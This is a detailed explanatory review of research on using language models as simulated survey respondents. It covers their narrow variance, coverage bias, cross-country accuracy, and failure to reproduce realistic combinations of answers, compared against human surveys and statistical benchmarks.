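Bisbee and colleagues used questions with a wider range of answers. On a feeling thermometer, people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral. The researchers built a persona for each of 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 ANES, using age, race, gender, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. In June 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo generated 30 sets of ratings per persona. The researchers compared ratings for the 11 groups that the ANES had asked about, including the two parties, Christians, Muslims, and gays and lesbians.

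The authors consider this an easy test. It concerns American politics, which the training text covers heavily, and both surveys predate the end of ChatGPT's training, so the model may have learned from published results.

ChatGPT put the groups in largely the same order as people did, and each of its averages fell within one standard deviation of the human average. That is a generous test because the standard deviation measures the spread of individual people's ratings. If it is 25 points, an average that is 20 points off still passes.

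When respondents were grouped by both party and race, ChatGPT's ratings of liberals, conservatives and the two parties were often 10 to 20 points off. Simulated Democrats felt warmer towards liberals and colder towards conservatives than real Democrats did. One possible reason is that people overestimate how extreme the other side is, and ChatGPT may have picked this up from their writing. Bisbee and colleagues tested this idea in their *Supporting Information* (2024) by changing "You are" to "I am" in the persona. The exaggeration shrank, but the average error grew for nine of the 11 groups.

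ChatGPT's answers also varied too little. They were on average only 40% as variable as the human answers, even though the researchers had set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each next word, as high as they could without getting gibberish. Lower settings narrowed the answers further.

### How lost variance misleads a study

Researchers use the spread of answers to decide how many people to recruit. Suppose a charity wants to know whether a video makes people feel warmer towards immigrants. It plans to show the video to one group and not to another, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. The number of people it needs in each group is

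*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, δ is the difference to detect, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detection. If real people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25, the charity needs 392 people per group. If it takes the standard deviation from simulated respondents and gets 12, the formula gives 91. The required number depends on the square of the standard deviation, and (12/25)² is 0.23, so the charity recruits about a quarter of the people it needs. Its real chance of detecting the effect is then about 27%, and it will probably conclude that a video that works doesn't.

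In an example from Bisbee and colleagues, American partisans rated their own party 47.4 points warmer than the other one in 2012, and a researcher wants to test whether this gap has since grown. Based on the later ANES data, the researcher would need 129 partisans for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, but ChatGPT's ratings give an estimate of only 16. The standard deviation was 31.4 in the human data and 16.1 in the simulated data, which alone would cut the required sample to about a quarter. ChatGPT also overstated the increase, at 12.5 points instead of 7.8, which reduced the estimate further.

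This matters because Argyle and colleagues had recommended using silicon samples to try out question wording and draw up analysis plans before a human study. Simulated answers may well reveal an awkward question, but a sample size based on them can be far too small.

### Relationships between traits and opinions

Political scientists often care less about averages than about who holds which opinion. They typically use a regression, which estimates how much ratings differ with one trait, such as age, among people who are alike on the other traits measured. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same regressions on the human and simulated ratings for each group and survey year. The resulting estimates, called coefficients, differed significantly between the two in 48% of cases, and 32% of those that differed had the opposite sign. A researcher using ChatGPT would therefore have got the direction of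 the relationship wrong in about 15% of all cases.

Some of these reversals are minor. With more than 7,000 respondents, even small differences are statistically significant, and the income coefficients were all within about 3 points of zero on the 100-point scale. The coefficients for party were much larger, and ChatGPT tended to exaggerate them. It came closest to the human results on ideology.

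### The same prompt three months later

The researchers also ran a simpler prompt in April, June and July 2023, using 1,440 made-up profiles. The June ratings were close to those from April. On 25 June OpenAI updated the model, and in July the relationship was

July rating = 19 + 0.75 × April rating

A rating of 10 in April became about 27 in July, while a rating of 90 became about 87. Within each party, the April and July ratings were almost uncorrelated, so the main result that remained after the update was the difference between the parties.

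The paper's main finding was originally that ChatGPT exaggerated hostility between the parties, with a gap in the April data about 6.5 times the gap among human respondents. Later runs supported this only inconsistently, and the finding now appears in the supplement. OpenAI withdrew the version used in April in September 2023, so nobody can repeat that run. Later studies have tested sensitivity to prompts and model versions much more widely.

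### Why both results can be right

Much of the difference comes from party and ideology, which both teams included in their personas and which closely track how Americans vote. Knowing that someone is a strong Republican is nearly enough to predict a vote for Trump, and GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans. For pure independents, it did little better than chance, even though their personas included race, age, ideology, church attendance and other traits. In a test that removed items from the 2016 backstories, GPT-3 could predict votes from either party or ideology, but did better with party.

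Bisbee and colleagues compared personas that had only demographic traits, only political traits, or both. Political traits alone gave almost the same average error as the full persona. Leaving out the political traits made the error much larger for ratings of the parties, liberals, conservatives, Muslims, and gays and lesbians, but made little difference for ratings of racial groups and the other religious groups, which depend less on politics.

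The choice of outcome also determined whether lost variance could show up. When a question has only two answers and a share *p* of people choose one of them, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so it depends only on the share. In 2016 the variances were almost the same, 0.245 for GPT-3's 43.2% and 0.249 for the respondents' 47.7%. On a thermometer, answers with the same average can have very different spreads. The average is 50 if everyone answers 50, and also if half answer 0 and half answer 100.

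Even in the vote test, some variation disappeared when the researchers converted probabilities into votes. GPT-3 gave a 26-year-old weak Republican from Arkansas a 77% chance of voting for Trump, which they counted as a Trump vote.

The models also differed. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further using human feedback, which Bisbee and colleagues list as a possible limitation of their test. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites research by Kirk and colleagues (2024) showing that such training makes a model's output less diverse, but cautions that this doesn't prove the training causes narrow survey answers.

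### Variance in later models

On single questions, the variation in newer models' answers has come closer to that in people's answers, though the models may still miss combinations of answers that real people give. In the October 2026 test on 15 European Social Survey questions described earlier, *Answering the persona, not the person* found that the variance of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers averaged 87% of the human level, and GPT-5-mini's averaged 62%. A study that used those variances to set its sample size would recruit 87% or 62% of the people it needs, a much smaller shortfall than in the ChatGPT example. The questions and personas differed from those in the ANES tests, so better models may not account for all of the improvement.

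But most of this variation came from differences between personas. Someone planning a study of people with similar backgrounds and values, such as retired women in small towns who care strongly about tradition, would still recruit far too few participants.

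## Tests across countries and social groups

The two ANES tests simulated Americans, whose politics are discussed widely on the English-language internet. A researcher can just as easily write a persona for a Malay shopkeeper in Singapore or a pensioner in rural Chile, but the model may have been trained on much less text by or about such people, which in survey terms is a coverage problem.

### Coverage error and its formula

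The size of a coverage error depends on how many people a poll leaves out and how much they differ from the rest. Write *w* for the share left out, *c* for the average answer among the people covered and *n* for the average among those left out. The true average is (1 − *w*)*c* + *wn*, and a perfect poll of the covered people would give *c*. The difference is

coverage bias = *w* × (*c* − *n*)

Suppose a poll misses 15% of adults, and support for a new tax is 60% among the adults it covers but 40% among those it misses. The poll's estimate is 60%, while true support is 57%. The 3-point bias is the share of adults missed times the 20-point gap between the two groups (0.15 × 20). As with nonresponse, weighting removes the bias only if the missing people think like the covered people they resemble.

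The formula multiplies the share of people excluded by how much their opinions differ from everyone else's, so excluding a small group causes little bias. Chile's Centro de Estudios Públicos (CEP), for example, excludes Easter Island, Palena and Antarctica from its national survey because they are hard to reach (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025, *Emulating Public Opinion*). Even if 0.5% of adults lived there and their opinions differed by 40 points, the bias would be 0.2 points.

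Von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024), in *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, note that people can be left out of a language model's training data because they are offline, because they read online but write little, or because the developers didn't select their writing. OpenAI trained GPT-3 largely on a few sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit and two collections of books, and 84% of the English Wikipedia's editors are men. Language matters too, since more than half of the text on the internet is in English and less than 5% is in German. Developers often then train the model further on the judgements of paid raters, and a group can be missing from the raters too.

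The comparison with survey coverage is loose in two ways. First, an address is either on a pollster's list or not, and census figures show roughly how many people the list misses. Nobody can calculate *w* for a model, because its training text documents groups to different degrees, and people who write nothing still appear in what others write about them. Second, a model still generates answers for the missing group, so if it is right about everyone else, the bias in its topline is *w* times its error for that group. In the tax example, a model that puts the group's support at 60%, the same as everyone else's, has the same 3-point bias as the poll. If it puts support at 50%, the bias is 1.5 points. If it exaggerates the group's opposition and puts support at 30%, the bias is −1.5 points. In the last two cases the topline is off by only 1.5 points, but the estimate for the group is off by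 10.

### Whose opinions early models matched

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 groups of Americans. It used 1,498 questions from 15 of Pew's panel surveys and recorded the probability each model gave to every answer. The main test used no personas, in order to show whose opinions each model resembled by default. Some of Pew's published results may have been in the models' training data.

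Their score depends on how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set of answers into the other:

alignment = 1 − (average distance moved) / (number of options − 1)

Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a group choose the four options from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a model gives those options 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%. The model's answers would have to move 0.6 steps on average to match the group's, out of a possible 3, so the alignment is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8. A score of 1 means the two sets of percentages are identical.

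All 60 groups were closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Models trained only on text came closest to moderate, Protestant or Catholic, and lower-income people. The OpenAI models with further training came closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. The table compares one model of each kind.

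| Group | davinci (text only) | text-davinci-003 (also human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The second model matched every group less well than the first, and the decline was about twice as large for very conservative people as for liberals. One reason the match worsened across all groups is that text-davinci-003 usually gave more than 99% probability to a single answer, such as approval of Joe Biden, while people within every group disagree.

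All nine models were a poor match for people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons. A lack of older raters might partly explain the result for the 65-and-over group, since OpenAI had reported that almost none of the raters for an earlier model were that old. It can't be the whole explanation, because the models without human feedback had the same weakness.

Santurkar and colleagues then gave models personas from 22 groups and asked them 500 contentious questions. Most models' answers moved closer to those of the group described, but by similar amounts for each group, so the models still matched some groups better than others. These models are now obsolete, and the size of those differences is weak evidence about current ones. Later studies have had to check whether a persona brings out opinions that the model had learned poorly.

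### Elections in Germany and the Czech Republic

Von der Heyde and colleagues simulated the 1,905 respondents to a German election study who had reported how they voted in the 2017 election. In July 2023 they gave GPT-3.5, in German, each person's age, income, religiosity, party identification, ideology, views on immigration and other traits. The test should have favoured the model because its training text ran to June 2021, well after the election.

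On average, GPT-3.5 matched 46% of the respondents' votes. It overestimated support for the Greens and the Left, as well as the number of non-voters, and underestimated support for the liberal FDP, the far-right AfD and small parties. Its estimated vote shares for the two largest parties didn't differ significantly from the survey's.

GPT-3.5 made these errors largely because it relied on party identification. Only about half of FDP and AfD voters identified with the party they voted for, and the model had trouble predicting how the rest voted. When a persona wanted less immigration, it correctly lowered the chance of a Green vote but didn't raise the chance of an AfD vote. A regression using the same traits did better, with an F1 score above 0.5 for both the AfD and the FDP, compared with about 0.3 for GPT-3.5. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines *precision* (the share of a party's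 predicted voters who did vote for it) with *recall* (the share of its actual voters whom the method identified). The regression had the advantage of learning from these respondents' own votes.

This could be because the training text contained little about AfD and FDP voters. It could also be because Germany has more parties, since any method will find it harder to guess among six parties than between two. The study tested whether the American results carried over to Germany and was not designed to explain why they didn't.

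*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) came within about 2.5 points per party of the official result of the 2021 Czech election with its best models, even though relatively little text is written in Czech. Its authors are academics, one of whom also works for the company distil labs. They wrote personas in Czech for 3,880 survey respondents, including each person's interest in politics and rating of their own living standard, but not their party or ideology. Four OpenAI models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1, gave each persona a probability of voting and a probability for each party. Multiplying the two gives the persona's contribution to a party's total, so someone with an 80% chance of voting and a 50% chance of choosing the party ANO adds 0.4 votes to ANO.

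GPT-4o's error was in the same range as that of the last polls by three Czech agencies. But the agencies published their polls before the vote, while the models' training data ran to October 2023 or later and included the result. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 directly for the election result, without personas, it missed by only 0.5 points on average, so the personas made its estimates less accurate.

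Neruda and colleagues argue that the personas add structure that the direct question can't provide. Personas more likely to support the centre-right coalition SPOLU were also more likely to support its rival, the Pirates and Mayors (a correlation of 0.76 with GPT-4o). This fits a panel study that found about 370,000 voters moving from the Pirates and Mayors to SPOLU late in the campaign, but the model could have learned this from post-election reporting too. Neruda and colleagues call elections an easy case because each one produces thousands of articles linking voters' backgrounds to their choices. They present the method as a way to explore what models have absorbed, not as a replacement for surveys.

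### Attitudes in Chile and Singapore

González-Bustamante and colleagues tested opinions that attract less commentary than votes do. Their benchmark was a CEP survey of 1,482 people in Chile, interviewed face to face in August and September 2024. They simulated each person's answers to 16 questions with four models and two prompts, one that included political attitudes and one that didn't, for a total of 189,696 answers. The test was out-of-sample for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, because OpenAI gives October 2023 as the training cutoff for both. However, the CEP has surveyed Chileans since 1986, so the models may have seen older results. Two firms, Empiria Lab and Pular Consulting, funded the work.

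The best results were for trust in political parties, where GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each matched 94% of respondents, with an F1 score of 0.911. But all three models almost certainly gave every persona the same answer, so these scores don't show that they can tell respondents apart. If 94% of people gave the same answer, a model that gave that answer to everyone would have a precision of 0.94² = 0.884 and an F1 score of 2 × 0.94² / 1.94 = 0.911, averaged over the possible answers in proportion to how common they are. The published precision is 0.883 for all three models. The two GPT models' scores for trust in Congress fit the same pattern.

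The models got the main fact right, that Chileans overwhelmingly distrust their parties. But a simulated poll would put distrust at 100%, when the human figure was 94%, and its data would not show who the other 6% were. On the state of the economy, a question that divides people more evenly, 13 models matched the answers of between 44% and 55% of respondents. Adding political attitudes to the persona lowered GPT-4o's score from 49% to 44%.

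GPT-5.4, a much newer model, had mixed results in Singapore. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used it to simulate the 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey, an academic survey conducted between 2017 and 2022. The model was given 14 demographic traits for each person and answered 27 questions on immigration and ethics as that person. The simulated averages differed from the human ones by about 0.4 standard deviations, and about 40% of individual answers matched, even though the human data was public long before OpenAI released the model.

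Some simulated averages were very close to the human ones. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), people rated euthanasia 4.06, and the simulated respondents rated it 4.10 in one version of the test. But people rated divorce 4.14, while the simulated respondents rated it above 6. For seven kinds of wrongdoing, including theft, bribery and benefits fraud, the simulated average was 1.00, so practically every simulated respondent rated them never justifiable. The human average for benefits fraud was 2.51. The simulated respondents also agreed almost unanimously that immigrants fill important job vacancies, while people were divided.

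Lam and colleagues compared two ways of prompting, and the "superiority" in their title is of one over the other, not over polling. Putting the whole questionnaire into one prompt ("fast") was at least as accurate overall as asking a few questions at a time ("slow"), with an average error of 0.37 standard deviations compared with 0.40. The fast method was clearly better on immigration and about even on ethics. It also cost about $300, half as much as the slow method, and took 50 hours of computing instead of 335. They recommend the fast method to researchers who have already accepted the limits of silicon sampling, and advise using either method only with great caution.

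### Does simulation help most where polling is hardest?

Simulated respondents would be most valuable for groups that pollsters struggle to reach, but Rothschild and colleagues expect the worst results for those same groups. A plausible reason is that these groups often leave little text for models to learn from. The task force adds that developers train public models to avoid controversial positions, which makes the models especially weak on emotionally charged topics and marginalised groups.

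The most direct evidence on thinly documented groups also comes from Singapore. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same World Values Survey data to test whether models could predict how a group, such as Malays aged 35 to 44, most commonly answered each of 214 questions. GPT-4.1 was right 57% of the time. Seven smaller open models averaged 45%, with 38% for Malays aged 35 to 44 and 49% for Chinese people aged 16 to 24. In general, the models did better on young, male, Chinese and Christian personas.

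A group's size in the population doesn't explain this pattern. Chinese Buddhists were the largest combination of ethnicity and religion in the survey, with 517 respondents, but the open models got only 44% of their answers right, the same as for Malay Muslims and below the 49% for Chinese Protestants. The paper's explanation is a cultural skew in the training text, which would suggest that the text contained more from Christians than from Buddhists. That would fit these results, but the study didn't measure how much text came from each group.

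Part of the gap may come from sampling error in the human data. The survey included only 41 Malays aged 35 to 44, so a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and the most common answer in the sample may not be the most common one in the population. Tan and colleagues reply that the most common answer led by at least as much in small groups as in large ones. But the same lead is less certain with 41 people than with 300, so this doesn't fully rule out sampling error.

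Training on human answers improved the open models considerably. Models trained on the most common answers of some groups were right 62% of the time about combinations of traits that weren't in the training data, such as particular ages within a religion. Predictions also improved for the groups where they had been least accurate, but some of these groups fell further behind in relative terms. For Malays aged 55 to 64, the average error fell from 31% of the answer scale to 22%, and for Chinese people aged 25 to 34, it fell from 24% to 15%. The gap stayed at about 7 points but grew relative to the remaining error.

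This is the best result here for using models to fill gaps, though it doesn't show that they can stand in for people a survey missed. The "unseen" combinations consisted of the same 2,012 respondents whose answers were used in training. For example, a 40-year-old Malay Muslim had already contributed to the training answers for Malays, for Muslims and for people in that age group. On 49 of the 214 questions, every group had the same most common answer anyway.

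Evidence from Chile is less consistent with the task force's suspicion. González-Bustamante and colleagues found no significant difference in GPT-4o-mini's accuracy between rural and urban people, or between women and men. Its F1 score was 3.4 points higher for people aged 45 to 59 than for those under 30, whereas the models tested in Singapore did better on the young. The Chilean study didn't compare education or income groups, where thin documentation might matter more.

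A group can also be hard to poll but well documented, or the reverse. Older Americans were among the groups that early models matched worst, yet pollsters don't find them especially hard to reach. Many opt-in panels have trouble with young adults, but young adults write a great deal online, so simulation could in principle help there. People who pay little attention to the news may be both hard to simulate and missing from polls. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, trained models on American news and talk shows and compared them with national surveys on COVID-19 and consumer confidence. The models were more accurate for people who followed the media closely. People who ignore the news may also tend to ignore political polls.

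None of these studies compared the cost of interviewing each group with the model's error for that group, so the task force's suspicion remains plausible but untested. A proper test matters most in places that lack good surveys, but von der Heyde and colleagues point out that researchers can check simulated answers only in countries that already have them. The CEP could generate opinions for Easter Island in minutes, but it would have to send interviewers there to check them.

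## Tests of whole respondents instead of single questions

Most of the tests so far scored each question separately. Such scores ignore which answers occur together, so a simulated sample can do well on every question and still consist of simulated respondents unlike anyone in the population.

Suppose a town asks residents whether they want more apartment buildings and whether they want a new bus lane. Real residents split evenly among the four combinations of answers, but simulated residents say either yes to both or no to both.

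| Apartments, bus lane | Real residents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 25% | 50% |
| Yes, no | 25% | 0% |
| No, yes | 25% | 0% |
| No, no | 25% | 50% |

Support for each proposal is 50% in both columns, so comparing toplines shows no error. Yet half of the real residents have no simulated counterpart. A council member looking for people who want apartments but no bus lane would find none in the simulation, although they make up a quarter of the town.

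The table shows a *joint distribution*, the share of people who give each combination of answers. Toplines limit it without fully determining it. If a share *a* of the population supports one proposal and a share *b* supports another, the share supporting both can be anything from *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) up to the smaller of *a* and *b*. In the town, the range is 0 to 50%.

### The respondent coverage gap

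With 100 questions, hardly any two people give identical answers, so a researcher can't simply count the real people who have an exact match. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, instead measure how far each real person is from the most similar simulated one. Kumagae works at the Japanese advertising group Hakuhodo DY. Their measure, the *respondent coverage gap*, takes four steps:

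1. Calculate the distance between two people. On a scale from 1 to 10, answers of 3 and 6 are a third of the scale apart, which counts as 0.33. If the options have no order, the same answer counts as 0 and a different one as 1. The distance is the average over all questions.
2. For each real person, find the nearest simulated respondent.
3. Take the 95th percentile of these distances, so that 95% of real people have a simulated respondent at least that close.
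4. Divide by the same figure for the distance from each real person to the nearest other real person.

If the 95th percentile of distance is 0.30 to the nearest simulated respondent and 0.24 to the nearest other human, the gap is 0.30/0.24 = 1.25. A value of 1 means the simulated sample represents people as well as a second human sample would. "Coverage" here means whether a real person has a similar simulated one, not whether a survey could have selected that person.

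Kumagae and Kaneko used 100 questions from the American part of the 2017 World Values Survey (2,594 people) and 100 from the 2024 ANES (5,453 people). They divided the respondents into groups that shared up to eight traits, such as women in their thirties. In late September 2026, six models each generated 100 simulated respondents for every group. The models answered one question at a time, with up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers in the prompt. Both surveys were already public, so the models' training text may have included some of the data.

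They compared the models with three statistical methods that use no language model. The simplest draws each answer independently from the group's real percentages. If 60% of a group believe in heaven, each made-up person has a 60% chance of believing in it, even one who doesn't believe in God. Another assumes that each group contains two types of people, and that each type has its own percentages. The third is a Gaussian copula, explained below.

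| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Second sample of real people | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Two types of people | 1.105 | 1.143 |
| Independent draws | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.199 | 1.332 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 1.353 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.346 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.272 | 1.370 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 1.347 |
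| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.275 | 1.277 |

All six models did worse than independent draws, which ignore any connection between answers. Gemma, Gemini and Llama produced respondents close to typical people and missed the unusual ones. On the ANES questions, the other three produced many respondents unlike anyone in the human sample.

The choice of the 95th percentile matters because it emphasises the people who are hardest to represent. At the median, which reflects a typical person, Gemma, Gemini and Llama came closer than independent draws (random combinations of answers) in five of their six results.

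Generating more respondents narrowed the gap slowly. Kumagae and Kaneko had three open models generate 10,000 respondents per group instead of 100, and the gaps on the World Values Survey were still between 1.09 and 1.13, while independent draws reached 1.00. If the trend continued, the models would need to generate at least half a million respondents per group to match 100 real people. The larger models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than independent draws on the ANES questions, but neither came close to the copula.

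### Why losing to a Gaussian copula matters

A Gaussian copula is a method for making up respondents whose answers match the percentages in the human data and roughly match its correlations. The analyst first ranks the human answers to each question, converts the ranks to positions on a bell curve and calculates the correlation between every pair of questions. To make up a person, a computer draws one random number per question from a bell curve, with the same correlations between the numbers. It then converts each number back into an answer. If half of the people said yes to a question, any number in the upper half of the curve becomes a yes.

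For two yes/no questions that each split evenly, the share of made-up people who say yes to both is

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

where ρ is the correlation between the two random numbers. With ρ = 0, the share is 25%, as among the real residents of the town. With ρ = 0.5 it is 33%, and with ρ = 1 it is 50%, as among the simulated ones.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) use a copula as a benchmark because it contains no information about politics or what the questions mean. In their view, a language model that can't beat the copula does no better than the correlations in the human data alone. Someone who already has a human survey and wants more respondents like those in it could generate better ones with a few lines of standard statistical code.

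The copula has an advantage in this comparison, because it is fitted to human answers to the same questions and the language models are not. In the main test, those answers came from the same people it was later compared with. When Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the statistical methods to one set of people and tested them on another, the copula still beat every language model. Independent draws did too, apart from a virtual tie with Llama on the ANES questions. But a researcher with no survey on a topic can't fit a copula, so these results don't show that a language model is useless in that situation.

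To separate wrong percentages from wrong combinations of answers, Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers until the percentages on every question matched the human ones. The gaps fell to between 1.13 and 1.15 on the World Values Survey and between 1.18 and 1.23 on the ANES. All six models then beat independent draws, so their combinations of answers did contain information. On the World Values Survey, however, the models covered only 7% to 27% of the distance between independent draws and the copula. The adjustment changed answers at random, which may have broken up some realistic combinations.

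### Opinions that fit together too closely

The simulated residents in the toy example resemble strict partisans, whose view on one issue reveals their view on the next. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found this pattern in three models and three American surveys. Among simulated respondents, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers.

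GPT-6.1-Sol, run in October 2026, was the most extreme. It was tested on only one of the three surveys and answered all of a persona's questions in a single request, which may have made its answers more consistent. Still, the result does not suggest that newer models avoid the problem.

Making the model answer more randomly weakens the correlations, but it also makes the answers less stable, and real people mostly repeat theirs. In one of the surveys, people moved to the other side of an issue in 8.1% of cases when asked again ten days later. Among simulated respondents from the open model Qwen, adjusted with the usual remedies, the figure was 15% to 18%, so a simulated panel would show about twice as much change of opinion as a real one.

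Bang and colleagues had more success giving each persona lasting quirks, such as being "somewhat more conservative" on climate than people with similar politics. Of the personas that repeated their answers about as consistently as people do, those with quirks came closest to the human correlations in all six combinations of survey and open model. However, the researchers assigned the quirks at random, so the quirks make the simulated public more varied but don't show which real Democrats hold conservative views on climate. The method also needed results by party from a human survey.

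*Answering the persona, not the person*, the European study described earlier, calls the underlying problem *over-determination*, meaning that the persona determines a simulated respondent's answers far more strongly than the same traits determine a real person's. The effect was especially strong on the question of whether children should learn obedience. There, differences between personas alone produced more variation in the models' answers than real people's answers showed in total.

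The models relied on traits whose wording resembled the question. For personal responsibility for climate change, the importance of caring for nature accounted for 25% of the predictable part of people's answers and 62% of GPT-5-mini's. Averaged over all 15 questions, country accounted for 32% of the predictable part for people and 9% for GPT-5-mini. When the researchers hid the most influential trait, the second most influential one usually took its place.

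As a result, simulated respondents differed from each other in fewer ways. A common measure of this is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between questions. For two questions with correlation *r*, the ratio is 2/(1 + *r*²), which is 2 for the real residents in the toy example and 1 for the simulated ones. For the 15 European questions, the ratio was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini.

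### Predicting Taiwanese answers from other answers

If a short list of traits makes simulated respondents too uniform, a researcher can also give the model a real person's answers to other survey questions. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* tested this with a telephone survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan after the January 2024 elections. Three open models received five demographic traits, including party, and a person's answers to 28 questions, then predicted the same person's answers to 14 others. The data is public, so the models may have seen it in training.

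The best language model, Qwen3.5 27B, predicted 52.1% of answers exactly. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have predicted 46.6% correctly. A random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, reached 58.3% after being trained on data from about 960 other respondents in the same survey.

The paper emphasises that Qwen came within about 6 points of the random forest without such training. But the prompt included the percentage of the population that gave each answer, so Qwen could have scored 46.6% by always picking the most common answer. Qwen beat that score by 5.5 points, less than half of the random forest's 11.7.

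Accuracy depended heavily on how closely answers to a question followed party lines. The three models averaged 67% when predicting which party respondents thought would best improve welfare, about the same as the random forest. When predicting respondents' positions on a scale from independence to unification with China, they averaged 23%, while the random forest reached 56%. The random forest had the same scale and the same information, so the paper's main explanation, that an 11-point scale is hard to predict, can't account for the gap. Safety training may make models cautious on this subject, but removing it improved one model's accuracy and reduced another's.

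The models' one advantage was that answers from Qwen and gpt-oss-120b were about 85% as spread out as people's, compared with 72% for the random forest.

### Digital twins as "funhouse mirrors"

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the model far more information. They built a digital twin of each person in the Twin-2K-500 dataset from that person's answers to more than 500 questions, on subjects including personality, reasoning and economic choices. Between April and June 2025 they invited the same people to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The twins answered the same questions as the people. The studies measured 164 outcomes, from willingness to share a news article to views on hiring by algorithm. Columbia Business School partly funded the work, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

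The main model was a version of GPT-4.1 dated 14 April 2025, so it is unlikely to have been trained on the new answers. But some of the studies repeated well-known experiments whose usual results it could have learned.

Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average distance between a twin's answer and the person's, measured as a share of the scale. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers also had twins who gave higher answers.

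| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 traits, including party and ideology | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers improved the ranking of people but barely brought the twins' answers closer to those people's actual answers. Suppose two people with the same traits answer 2 and 4 on a 7-point scale. Twins based on traits alone might both answer 3, while twins that also use the 500 answers might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs of twins are off by one point on average, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

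Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

- *Insufficient individuation.* The twins' answers were less spread out than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- *Stereotyping.* Twins with 500 answers resembled twins with only 14 traits more than they resembled the real people.
- *Representation bias.* Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
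- *Ideological bias.* Twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- *Hyper-rationality.* Twins showed nearly perfect knowledge on factual questions. They failed to reproduce some common biases in new experiments, yet showed a strong bias towards the default option in a classic one, probably because they had learned the published result.

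A correlation of 0.2 is low, but people's answers are hard to predict by any method. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same 500 answers, plus up to 650 people's answers to the new question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29, and it needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins. A researcher who only needs a rough ranking of who is more likely to support an idea could therefore get one from the twins without a new survey. Newer models may not make the twins more accurate, since neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro did better overall than GPT-4.1.

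### Which uses need whole respondents

If a newspaper reports only the share of people who approve of the president, the simulated respondents can be implausible as long as the overall percentage is right. But their combinations of traits and answers must be right for a *crosstab*, which breaks an answer down by age, party or another answer, and for a *segment*, a group defined by several traits or opinions that a campaign wants to target.

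*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested both kinds of use with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used public data from two surveys, which the models may have seen in training. When asked for the probability of each answer, most of the models came close to the overall percentages among Americans. But they exaggerated the differences between groups two- to fourfold. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulation.

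When Chen and colleagues used the simulated answers to find the group that scored highest on a question, they got the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. Sampling error may explain some of these misses, since the simulated figures come from about 100 respondents per question and the human figures from thousands. The result still conflicts with the advice in *Answering the persona, not the person* that simulated respondents are suitable for comparing broad segments, though not for studying differences within them. A campaign would be unwise to choose its target group from simulated answers alone.

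Explanations of public opinion also depend on how people's answers combine. A researcher who asks whether distrust of banks leads people to oppose a trade deal starts by checking how the two opinions correlate. If the model links both opinions too closely to party, its simulated answers can show a strong correlation where real people's answers show almost none.

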